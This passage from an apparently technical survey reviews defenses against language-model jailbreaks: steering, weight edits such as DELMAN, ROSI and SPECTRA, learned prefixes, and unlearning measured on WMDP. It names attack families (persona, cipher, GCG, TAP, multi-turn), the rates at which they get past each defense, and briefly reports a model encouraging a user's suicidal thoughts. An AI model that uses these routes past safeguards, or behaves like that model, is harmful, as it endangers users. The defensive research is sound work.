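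AlphaSteer raised the share of jailbreaks resisted from 20.6% to 97.3% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.7% to 98.2% in Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-8B also ended above 90%. The three models answered between 1.2 and 2.8 percentage points fewer XSTest questions than before, and their mathematics scores stayed within 3 points of the originals. AlphaSteer was weakest against jailbreaks written in cipher on Llama, where resistance rose from 0% to 63%. The researchers say they do not know how well the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

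AlphaSteer scores higher than AdaSteer on Qwen and Gemma, but the two studies used partly different jailbreaks and report different baselines for the same models, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better. Neither study closely tested harmless requests near the hole, where Canesse and colleagues later found larger side effects from both methods on some models.

### Keeping the model in its usual persona

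These methods all act on refusal. A jailbreak that gives the model a persona can also fail if the model doesn't take on the persona. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a direction that represents how far a model has moved from its usual role as an assistant.

Researchers prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. They recorded activations while the models answered questions, both in character and as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the direction given by the average activation for the normal assistant minus the average across the characters. Adding this direction to the models' activations reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, usually by redirecting the answer rather than causing a refusal. When a prompt cast Llama as an environmental extremist and asked how to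 disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

To avoid pushing when the model is already behaving normally, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. For an axis v of length 1, the rule is:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The dot product h · v is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed, so the "cap" is a floor. If τ is 5 and the activation is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the activation is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the position to 5.

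The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 recorded answers, both in and out of character. This is close to the normal assistant's average position. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to later part of each model.

They tested it on 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these jailbreaks, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions alone. Capping cut harmful answers in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%, with no measured loss of capability on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

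This still leaves about two fifths of the harmful answers. If jailbreaks succeeded 80% of the time, a 60% reduction would lower that to 32%, and an attacker with a few tries would probably succeed. The result may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best layers and cap using the same jailbreaks and capability tests they report results on. None of the four capability tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

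Capping may be more valuable for failures that involve no attack. In simulated conversations, models moved away from the assistant end of the axis when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature, but stayed near it during coding and writing tasks. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this behavior. A filter for known jailbreak wording would have missed that conversation because it contained none.

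### Steering individual features

The directions discussed so far come from averages over many prompts, so they can mix refusal with topic, style or format. Researchers can look for cleaner directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable pattern, such as a refusal.

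O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. For any token, only 32 of the features are active. The researchers recorded one refusal, found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two of its tokens, and tested which of them increased refusal when amplified. They then fixed the best one at a high value, c, for every input. If z is the feature's normal value and d is the direction it represents, the effect on the activation is:

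h′ = h + (c − z)d

So this is still vector addition, without a gate. The vector comes from the autoencoder's list, and less of it is added when the feature is already active. The table gives results for the stronger of two settings. In the multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker builds up to a harmful request over several messages. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Change to Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused | Multi-turn jailbreak success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU score |
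|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% |
| Written safety instruction | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% |
| One feature amplified | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% |

A written instruction worked slightly better than steering against the multi-turn jailbreak and reduced the model's performance much less. Over-refusal probably doesn't explain the drop in the knowledge score under steering, because the model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions. The feature seems to be involved in more than refusal, which makes it less likely that steering with features gives cleaner control.

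O'Brien and colleagues may have steered too strongly. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, July 2026) addressed this by comparing feature amplification with plain addition of the refusal direction at equal perturbation, meaning that both changed the activations by the same amount relative to their size. Before either intervention, the model, Gemma-2-9B, gave harmful answers to the test prompts 90.8% of the time and scored 70.0% on GSM8K.

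| Size of change | Harmful answers, plain addition | Harmful answers, features | GSM8K, plain addition | GSM8K, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36.3% | 17.3% | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| 0.36 | 22.7% | 8.5% | 67.7% | 26.6% |
| 0.47 | 14.2% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 4.1% |

Amplifying features stopped more harmful answers than plain addition at every size, but it destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. The methods are more fairly compared at equal safety: with each set to reduce harmful answers to 30%, plain addition lowered the GSM8K score by about 3 points and feature amplification lowered it by about 19. Plain addition was therefore the better tool for adding refusal in the one model tested, but this comparison leaves out over-refusal, which is plain addition's main weakness.

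A newer method uses features differently. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, published in August, argue that amplifying refusal can fail because the features that support the harmful answer are still active. Their method first lets the model begin its answer without steering and calculates which features contribute most to that beginning. It then runs the model again with those features set to zero throughout the answer, while adding to a fixed set of refusal features for the first few tokens:

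- z′ = 0 for features that support the harmful answer
- z′ = z + b for refusal features, at the start of the answer only
- z′ = z for all other features

An optional gate applies the steering only to prompts it rates as high risk. To test the method, Ding and colleagues wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. REINS substantially reduced harmful answers on this set and on three existing benchmarks, and largely preserved general ability. Some of the older feature methods barely changed the answers. Others lowered the rate of harmful answers only by making the model produce broken text, which an evaluator can mistake for a safe response.

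The test used the base versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion and 4 billion weights, which lack the usual safety training. This makes it closer to a test of installing refusal than of repairing a hole in a finished chatbot. It is not yet known whether the method works as well on models that already refuse most harmful requests.

### What steering needs in practice

Steering a model requires reading and changing its activations. The developer can do this, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Customers who use a closed model over the internet normally can't, so they have to either wait for the developer to act or put a filter around the model themselves.

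Steering also needs tuning for each model, because a vector computed for one model has no meaning in another and the size of activations varies. When Canesse and colleagues set up plain addition on four models, the best strength was 0.25 for Mistral 7B and 550 for Gemma 3 4B. The developer must also choose which layers to steer and, if there is a gate, set its threshold. Tuning is still quick compared with retraining. Lee and colleagues report that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and that the search for a good threshold takes most of that time.

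Getting enough examples can be a bigger obstacle. Canesse and colleagues used 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compute the condition vector for CAST. For the refusal directions in AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, they used 300 harmful prompts that the model answered and 1,200 that it refused. A developer who has just learned of a jailbreak may have only a handful of successful prompts and would need to generate variants. But Lee and colleagues found that CAST stops improving fairly early as the number of examples grows, so a developer may not need a very large collection.

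Finally, the developer has to control the software that serves the model, since that software applies the steering. Adding a vector takes little computation, though REINS has to start each answer twice. Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that AdaSteer balanced speed and protection well compared with other defenses. Because the weights stay the same, a developer can switch steering off at once if it causes trouble, or use different settings for different customers. Attackers who know about the steering may still find ways around it.

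## Can editing a few weights close a jailbreak?

A weight edit becomes part of the model, so it works wherever the model runs, whereas steering works only while the developer's software keeps applying it. On models with 7 or 8 billion weights, such edits have cut the average success rate of known jailbreaks from as much as 86% to less than 10%. They need few examples, and the newer methods calculate the new weights directly instead of training them. As with steering, the main difficulty is that an edit acts on every input, so it has to affect jailbreaks much more than harmless requests.

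### A feed-forward layer as a memory

Researchers first developed weight editing to correct facts in a model, such as the name of a country's president. The best-known methods treat each feed-forward layer as a memory of keys and values.

The step has two stages. The layer first turns a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, the key k, in which each number shows how strongly some pattern is present. A matrix W then turns the key into the value v, which the layer adds to the residual stream:

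v = Wk

On this account, a jailbreak succeeds when the key for a harmful request retrieves a value that leads toward a helpful answer. An engineer repairs this by changing W so that the same key retrieves a value that leads toward a refusal.

Let k* be the harmful key and v* the value that should replace its current one. Many matrices would send k* to v*, and the best choice is the one that disturbs other keys least. If the columns of K are keys from ordinary text and the columns of V are their current values, the problem is to choose W′ to minimize

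‖W′K − V‖², subject to W′k* = v*

In practice, researchers relax the condition slightly and accept a small error on k* if this reduces the errors elsewhere. The solution is then a formula:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ (C + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹, where C = KKᵀ

The correction, v* − Wk*, is the difference between the value the engineer wants and the one the layer now gives. Everything after it determines how much of the correction each key receives. The matrix C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction among the keys, and its inverse makes the edit small along the heavily used ones. To edit several keys at once, the engineer replaces k* and v* with matrices that have one column per key.

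Suppose keys have only two numbers, and ordinary text mostly uses the first, so that C has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the harmful key is (2, 2), then k*ᵀ(C + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ is (0.05, 0.4). A key's dot product with this vector is the share of the correction it receives. The harmful key gets 90%, an ordinary key at (2, 0) gets 10%, and a harmless key at (2, 1), which partly resembles the harmful one, gets 50%. The formula protects ordinary text well, but it protects harmless requests similar to the harmful one much less.

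### From LED to EVA

An early editing method still used training, but only on selected layers. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed layers from several models and found that most of the layers that refusal depended on were early ones. They also found that during a successful jailbreak, several of the last layers already favored the harmful answer. Their method, LED, used 200 harmful prompts paired with safe responses to train early and middle layers until those last layers favored a refusal.

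The side effects depended on which layers the researchers edited. In Mistral-7B, they edited five early layers and three middle ones, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation marked out of 10, fell from 7.26 to 7.08. When they edited eight early layers instead, three of four jailbreaks worked less often, but the score fell to 6.64. They attribute the larger drop to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

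*DELMAN* (February 2025) uses the key-value formula. Wang, Weng and colleagues started from 200 harmful requests. For each one, GPT-4 picked out the word or phrase that made the request harmful and wrote five sentences containing it. They averaged the keys at that word across the five sentences to get k*. For v*, they searched for the value that made the model most likely to give one stock refusal. The search also penalized changes to the model's answer when someone asks what the word means, so that a question like "what is a bomb" would still get an answer. They then applied the formula to one matrix in each of two layers.

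In May 2026, the same group extended the method in *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and tested it on three more language models and on models that accept images. The table gives average attack success over five jailbreaks for LED, and over three jailbreaks and four sets of harmful requests for DELMAN and EVA.

| Method | Model | What changes | Attack success | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
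| LED | Mistral-7B | 8 layers | 97.0% → 11.3% | 7.26 → 7.08 |
| LED | Llama-2-7B | 6 layers | 20.8% → 0.4% | 6.55 → 6.48 |
| DELMAN | Vicuna-7B | One matrix in each of 2 layers | 82.1% → 6.7% | 6.77 → 6.84 |
| DELMAN | Llama-2-7B | One matrix in each of 2 layers | 23.2% → 0.1% | 6.89 → 6.31 |
| EVA | Mistral-7B | One matrix in each of a few layers | 86.3% → 8.9% | 7.93 → 7.35 |
| EVA | Llama-3.1-8B | One matrix in each of a few layers | 31.4% → 0.3% | 7.79 → 7.44 |
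| EVA | Qwen2.5-7B | One matrix in each of a few layers | 63.4% → 1.2% | 8.82 → 8.48 |

All three methods stop most of these jailbreaks. The examples for DELMAN and EVA came from only one of the four sets of requests, so their edits also work on new requests. Editing Llama-2 with requests from a single category, such as chemical and biological harm, often reduced attack success in other categories too. This is probably because the keys of harmful words from different categories overlap, as Wang, Weng and colleagues found.

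The effect on ordinary use is harder to judge. LED looks nearly harmless in its own paper, but when Wang, Weng and colleagues applied their own version to Vicuna-7B, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.77 to 3.70. A competitor's version may be poorly tuned, but the gap suggests LED needs careful tuning. DELMAN and EVA lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points in four of five models. Most scores on seven narrower tasks, such as summarizing and judging sentiment, changed little. The mathematics result is doubtful, however, because it gives Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, 98% on GSM8K, higher than the 96% that the much stronger Qwen2.5-7B scored in Sheng and colleagues' tests.

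A bigger concern is that DELMAN and EVA attach the refusal to particular words. Two of the three jailbreaks in the tests are automated searches that add text around a harmful request but leave the request readable, so the edited key is usually present. A jailbreak in cipher might not contain the harmful word, and neither study tried one. Harmless uses of a word may also trigger the refusal, for example by a novelist or a safety engineer, because averaging the word's key over several sentences makes it less dependent on context. The penalty in the search for v* covers only simple questions about a word's meaning, and tasks like summarizing everyday chats contain few such words, so they are a weak test for this problem.

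The attack prompts were also easier to defend against than they might have been, because the researchers had generated them against the unedited models. When they generated new ones against the edited models, the average attack success rate rose from 6.8% to 11.2% for Vicuna, from 8.9% to 12.2% for Mistral and from 1.2% to 11.3% for Qwen. It stayed below 1% for both Llama models.

In the image tests, the choice of key mattered a lot. A model that accepts images turns each one into many tokens, and EVA edits the key of the image token that gets the most attention from the harmful word. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut the success rate of an attack combining a harmful picture with text from 51% to 0%, while the score on a general test of image understanding fell only from 56.9 to 55.5. Editing the key of a random image token also stopped the attack, but the general score fell to 10.4. In LLaVA-1.5-7B,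 editing only the keys of words reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack slightly, from 37% to 33%. Editing the image key as well reduced it to 13%.

### An edit as a built-in form of steering

With a single key, the DELMAN update multiplies a column of numbers by a row of numbers. Mathematicians call the result a rank-one matrix. Every rank-one edit has the form W′ = W + dgᵀ, where d and g are vectors, and its effect on an input x is easy to work out:

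W′x = Wx + (g · x)d

This edit steers the model by adding the vector d to the matrix's usual output, with a strength of g · x, where x is the matrix's input. The vector g acts as a gate and is stored in the weights, so no extra software has to run. In DELMAN, d is the correction and g comes from the harmful key. Other methods use the refusal direction as d.

The simplest of these is ROSI, short for rank-one safety injection. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute a refusal direction s of length 1 from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They then change every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

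W′ = W + αsw̄ᵀ

Here α sets the strength and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The added amount is α(w̄ · x), where w̄ · x is the average of the numbers in the output Wx. Nothing in the formula makes this average larger for harmful prompts, so ROSI is close to adding the refusal direction to every input. It relies on a low α to keep the model useful.

The researchers edited nine models that already had safety training. On WildJailbreak, the hardest of their jailbreak benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 89.4% to 44.6% in Yi-6B. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Compliance with 512 ordinary instructions fell from 100% to 99.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 98.6% to 91.4% in the smallest model, with half a billion weights.

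The researchers also tried ROSI on models deliberately trained to ignore safety. These models refused too rarely for the researchers to measure the direction as usual, so they added a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, computed the direction, and then removed the instruction. One edited model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, gave safe responses to 100% of plain harmful requests, up from 65.8%. But one family of jailbreaks still succeeded against it 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%. Because an edit can restore ordinary refusals and still leave most jailbreaks working, Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend combining ROSI with other defenses.

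### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a chat model on medical, legal or financial text, and the model may then refuse fewer harmful requests even if the text was harmless. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) introduces an edit for such models, SPECTRA, which writes the original model's refusal direction r into at most two matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model.

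To limit the side effects, they first run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and record the outputs of the matrix W. They then find the directions that account for most of these outputs, which together form the harmful subspace. The matrix Π keeps the part of a vector that lies in this subspace and discards the rest. The edit is:

W′ = W + αrrᵀΠW

Let x be an input and h = Wx the output before the edit. The new output is:

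h′ = W′x = Wx + αrrᵀΠWx

h′ = h + αr(rᵀΠh)

h′ = h + βr, where β = αrᵀΠh

Because rᵀΠh is a single number, the edit is the same as steering along r with a strength β that depends on the input. Chhabra and colleagues argue that β is large for harmful prompts and close to zero for harmless ones, so the edit needs no separate gate.

In the toy model, the choice of subspace determines whether the edit can block the jailbreak without also blocking the chemistry question. Let the model's points be the outputs of W, let r be (1, 0), and set α to 0.8. If Π keeps everything, the edit increases the first number by 80%. The jailbreak moves from 1.5 to 2.7 and the chemistry question from 1.8 to 3.24, so the model refuses both. If the harmful subspace is only the line from the origin through the jailbreak at (1.5, 3), the jailbreak still moves to 2.7, but the chemistry question moves only to 2.4, and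 the model answers it. If the line ran through the typical harmful prompt at (4, 1) instead, the chemistry question would cross the threshold at a lower strength than the jailbreak.

Even in the favorable case, the edit shifts the output for the harmless question, because that output has a component in the harmful subspace. In the real models, this subspace covers about half to three quarters of all dimensions. An output pointing in a random direction would keep about 70% of its length when projected onto half of the dimensions. Harmless prompts share grammar and vocabulary with harmful ones, so their outputs probably keep even more.

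Measurements on a medical version of Llama-2-7B suggest that the choice of direction protects harmless prompts more than the subspace does. At the last prompt token, β was much larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones with the original model's refusal direction, but the difference was small with the fine-tuned model's direction and the same subspace. A few tokens earlier, β differed little between harmful and harmless prompts with either direction.

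If the subspace contains nearly all of r, which is likely when it covers at least half of the dimensions, β is roughly proportional to the refusal signal already in the output. The edit can then amplify a weak signal, but it adds little where a jailbreak has removed the signal completely.

### How well SPECTRA works

Chhabra and colleagues first applied the edit to the medical Llama-2's full matrices instead of the subspace. With the original model's direction, this cut the success rate of GCG, an automated search for text that breaks refusals, from 31% to 4%. But for attacks that change how the model picks its tokens, one measure rose from 1.4% to 2.8% while the other fell from 18.4% to 10.8%.

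The next table gives results for the complete method, which includes the subspace. TAP is an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The last column covers plain harmful requests from the model's own field.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG success | TAP success | Harmful requests in its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 31% → 6% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
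| Llama-2-7B, law | 66% → 43% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 62% → 47% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, medical | 36% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 66% → 1% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The method worked very well on Gemma, except that TAP succeeded slightly more often on the finance model. GCG still succeeded more than 40% of the time on two of the three Llama models, although the researchers made this test harder by rerunning the search on each edited model.

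On the medical Llama-2, the only model with results both with and without the subspace, the subspace made no clear difference to safety. GCG succeeded 6% of the time with it and 4% without it. The subspace is meant to reduce side effects, and false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points when it was used. However, that comparison leaves out the full-matrix edit, so it does not show how much of this result is due to the subspace. The harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction also came from the same collection as the test instructions, and few of them resemble harmful requests.

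In the same comparison, ROSI raised false refusals by 5.7 to 9.5 points, and CAST, the gated steering method, raised them by 56 to 66 points. The CAST figure is far above what Lee and colleagues measured and probably reflects poor tuning. SPECTRA also needs tuning for each model. On single-question tests, the largest drop after the SPECTRA edit was in reading comprehension for the finance version of Gemma, from 91% to 86%. Scores changed more, in both directions, on a test of multi-turn conversation. The finance Gemma's score for following earlier instructions fell from 29.4 to 13.0, while the medical Gemma's rose from 10.1 to 23.5. The models scored low on this test even before the edit, so it is weak evidence either way.

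SPECTRA compensates for damage elsewhere in the model without repairing it. In the medical Llama-2, fine-tuning had weakened the edited layer's refusal signal by about a quarter, but almost none of this loss came from changes to that layer's own weights. The layer was receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers.

### A patch that leaves every weight alone

A learned prefix also changes a model's behavior without special steering software, and it leaves all existing weights unchanged. It consists of 50 trained vectors placed before the prompt, and later tokens can draw on them through attention. Arif and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests as well as on toxic language. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ordinary instructions until each complied with 68% to 70% of 320 harmful requests. Adding a prefix reduced compliance to zero in all three models, while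 a written safety instruction reduced it only to between 28% and 57%.

This was an easier test than those for DELMAN or SPECTRA, because it used plain harmful requests and the researchers had themselves weakened the models. They measured fluency but not refusals of harmless requests, so they might have missed some over-refusal caused by the prefix. The same classifier selected the training examples and judged the results, which may favor the prefix.

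The practical advantages are clearer. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix is a 4.7-megabyte file, while the model is 13 gigabytes. Training the prefix to reduce toxicity took 1,079 examples and less than two hours, and using it slowed the model by 2.5%. A customer can remove it by deleting the file. The prefix imitates a safer model, which can come from a different family, and the developer only needs to see that model's answers.

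### What an edit gains over steering, and what it loses

A weight edit needs no special software when the model runs. This matters most for open-weight models, because people who download one get the edit with the weights, but usually run the model with standard programs that would ignore a steering vector. An edit also adds no delay, since the matrices stay the same size. Wang, Qiu and colleagues needed 0.4 hours on one graphics processor to edit Vicuna-7B and measured no slowdown afterwards.

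In exchange, the developer gives up some control over when the correction applies. A gated steering program can switch off completely for a given prompt, but a rank-one edit can't. Its strength is g · x, so a prompt that scores half as harmful gets half the correction. This is less of a problem for edits based on keys, because the layer computes a key with a nonlinear function that can leave an entry near zero when its pattern is absent. For edits to attention matrices, as in ROSI and SPECTRA, the only protection is that harmless inputs happen to score low.

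An edit is also harder to adjust after release. To weaken it or switch it off for one customer, the developer has to run a second copy of the model or subtract the change. The developer can't adjust copies that others have already downloaded. Each edit changes the weights that the next one starts from, so side effects may accumulate as the developer patches more holes.

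## Can a model be made to forget what a jailbreak would extract?

Stronger refusal leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still extract it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove that knowledge. If it works, a jailbroken model may agree to help, but its answer will be useless. Current methods can lower scores on tests of dangerous knowledge to near chance, with little loss of general ability. For most of these methods, though, a little more training brings much of the knowledge back.

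### Forgetting facts and forgetting to comply

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for two aims. Some methods try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to modify a virus. Others try to remove the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests, usually by training it to refuse. These methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model.

Removing knowledge is attractive because every jailbreak that asks for the missing facts would fail, so the developer doesn't need to know which one an attacker will use. But this only helps when the harm depends on facts the model can do without. A model needs no special knowledge to write a threatening letter, so there is nothing to remove, and the developer has to reduce the model's tendency to comply instead.

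### The WMDP test

Most studies of dangerous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 of them on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

The test measures dangerous knowledge indirectly, because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or is part of the dangerous material, and removed anything sensitive. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model can combine what it knows into a working plan.

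Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Researchers count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal alone can't conceal the model's knowledge.

To make a model unlearn a subject, researchers need two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose. Li and colleagues used research papers related to the questions for biology, and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before. For this they used Wikipedia articles, because a retain set too similar to the forget set tended to reteach the model the same material. They didn't try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

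### Three training objectives

Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to a text x. Ordinary training raises p(x) for the texts in the training data. Gradient ascent, one of the earliest unlearning methods, reverses this and minimizes:

L = average of log p(x) over the forget set

Because log p(x) has no lower limit, training keeps lowering it after the model has stopped producing the text. The extra changes to the weights damage other abilities.

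Negative preference optimization, or NPO, compares p(x) with p₀(x), the probability under the original model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a formula for it that simplifies to:

L = average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r = p(x)/p₀(x)

The pressure on a text is the slope of this loss with respect to log p(x), which is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The constant β sets how quickly the pressure fades as the text becomes less likely. When β is 1, the slope is 1 at the start of training, 0.18 once the text is ten times less likely, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Under gradient ascent, the slope stays at 1.

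Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the model's outputs. Li and colleagues' method, representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on its activations. Let h(t) be the activation for token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) the same activation in the original model. RMU minimizes a sum of two terms:

L = L(forget) + α · L(retain)

L(forget) = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L(retain) = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

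The vector u has length 1 and points in a random direction that stays fixed during training. Because c is large, the first term pushes activations for hazardous text toward a distant, meaningless point, and later layers can extract little useful information from them. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes only three layers.

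In the toy model, suppose hazardous text lies at (4, 1), ordinary text lies at (1, 1), u is (0.6, 0.8), and c is 50. RMU pushes the hazardous text toward (30, 40) and keeps the ordinary text at (1, 1). The harmless chemistry question at (1.8, 1) belongs to neither set, so the objective doesn't determine where it ends up.

### How much RMU removes

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models and checked the side effects with MMLU and MT-Bench.

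| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on the dangerous questions fell most of the way to 25%, and the general scores hardly changed. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that lowered the biology score most reduced it only to 43.8%, and it also cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43.

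RMU mostly damages knowledge close to its target. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped sharply, while scores on college biology and college computer science held up. The chemistry question in the toy model illustrates the same problem. The Wikipedia articles used in training don't contain the information needed to tell where legitimate virology ends and hazardous virology begins.

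RMU also passed two early checks for hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. The
second check used GCG, the automated search for text that breaks refusals, on one question from each subject. GCG quickly got the answers from the original Yi-34B but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after more than seven hours. However, Li and colleagues conceded that a method that changes three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

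### Unlearning the tendency to comply

Two methods aim directly at jailbreaks. In *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) observe that certain layers tend to produce affirmative words when the model faces a harmful prompt. Their method, Layer-AdvPatcher, finds those layers and uses them to generate additional harmful answers, which show the different ways the layers can fail. It then trains the layers to unlearn this behavior. In tests on two models with four sets of requests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks and the harmfulness of the answers while keeping responses to safe requests intact.

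Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, first asked why earlier defenses of this kind fail. In a Llama-2 model that such a defense had trained on plain harmful requests, they located the weights that mattered most for those requests and the weights that mattered most for successful jailbreaks. The two groups barely overlapped in the middle layers, but toward the last layers the jailbreaks' paths through the network converged with the path of a plain harmful request. The defense had changed the weights that plain requests use, and the jailbreaks reached the same harmful answer through other weights.

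Their method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning, therefore repeats three steps during training:

1. It selects jailbreak prompts that still work on the current version of the model and generates variants of them.
2. It traces which feed-forward connections contribute most to a compliant opening, leaves out those that ordinary tasks also need, and keeps the top 0.05%.
3. It trains those connections to produce a refusal.

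The objective for the third step has three parts:

L = L(refusal) + β · L(safe) + λ · L(utility)

L(refusal) is small when the model gives a standard refusal. L(safe) is small when its activations are close to the average for safe behavior. L(utility) is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, and it can change weights throughout the model. The constants β and λ set the balance among the three terms.

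The table compares the method, called JPU, with CKU, which was the strongest earlier unlearning defense in most of the tests. AutoDAN is an automated search that produces readable jailbreaks. The mixed set contains 70,000 prompts from six jailbreak methods.

| Jailbreak success | Llama-2-7B, original | With CKU | With JPU | Llama-3-8B, original | With CKU | With JPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
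| GCG | 11.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| AutoDAN | 20.8% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 18.7% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Changes to how the model picks tokens | 19.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Mixed set | 21.2% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 16.4% | 14.1% | 12.2% |

JPU did well on Llama-2, but on Llama-3 it stopped only about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in the mixed set, the broadest test. The mixed set uses the same short list of harmful requests as the training prompts, although the full jailbreak prompts differ, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

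The over-refusal rate on XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions fell from 28.8% to 22.4% for Llama-2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% for Llama-3. MT-Bench scores dropped by about 0.1 for both models.

Further tests on Llama-2 support the diagnosis. When the researchers trained the same number of randomly chosen weights, the mixed set of attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time, almost as often as against the original model. When they trained the right weights, the success rate was 7.9% with a fixed collection of jailbreaks and 4.4% with a collection that changed along with the model. The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal, and updating the jailbreaks during training also helps.

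JPU's objective does not remove facts from the model, so a jailbreak that uses another route still extracts the same answer as before. Despite its name, the method belongs with the repairs to refusal in earlier sections.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A low WMDP score could mean that a model has lost the knowledge or that it has merely stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of the difference. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a model has truly lost the date, then its weights would look no different had the right answer been 1949, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols:

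I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the set of weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the set after it, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
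2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

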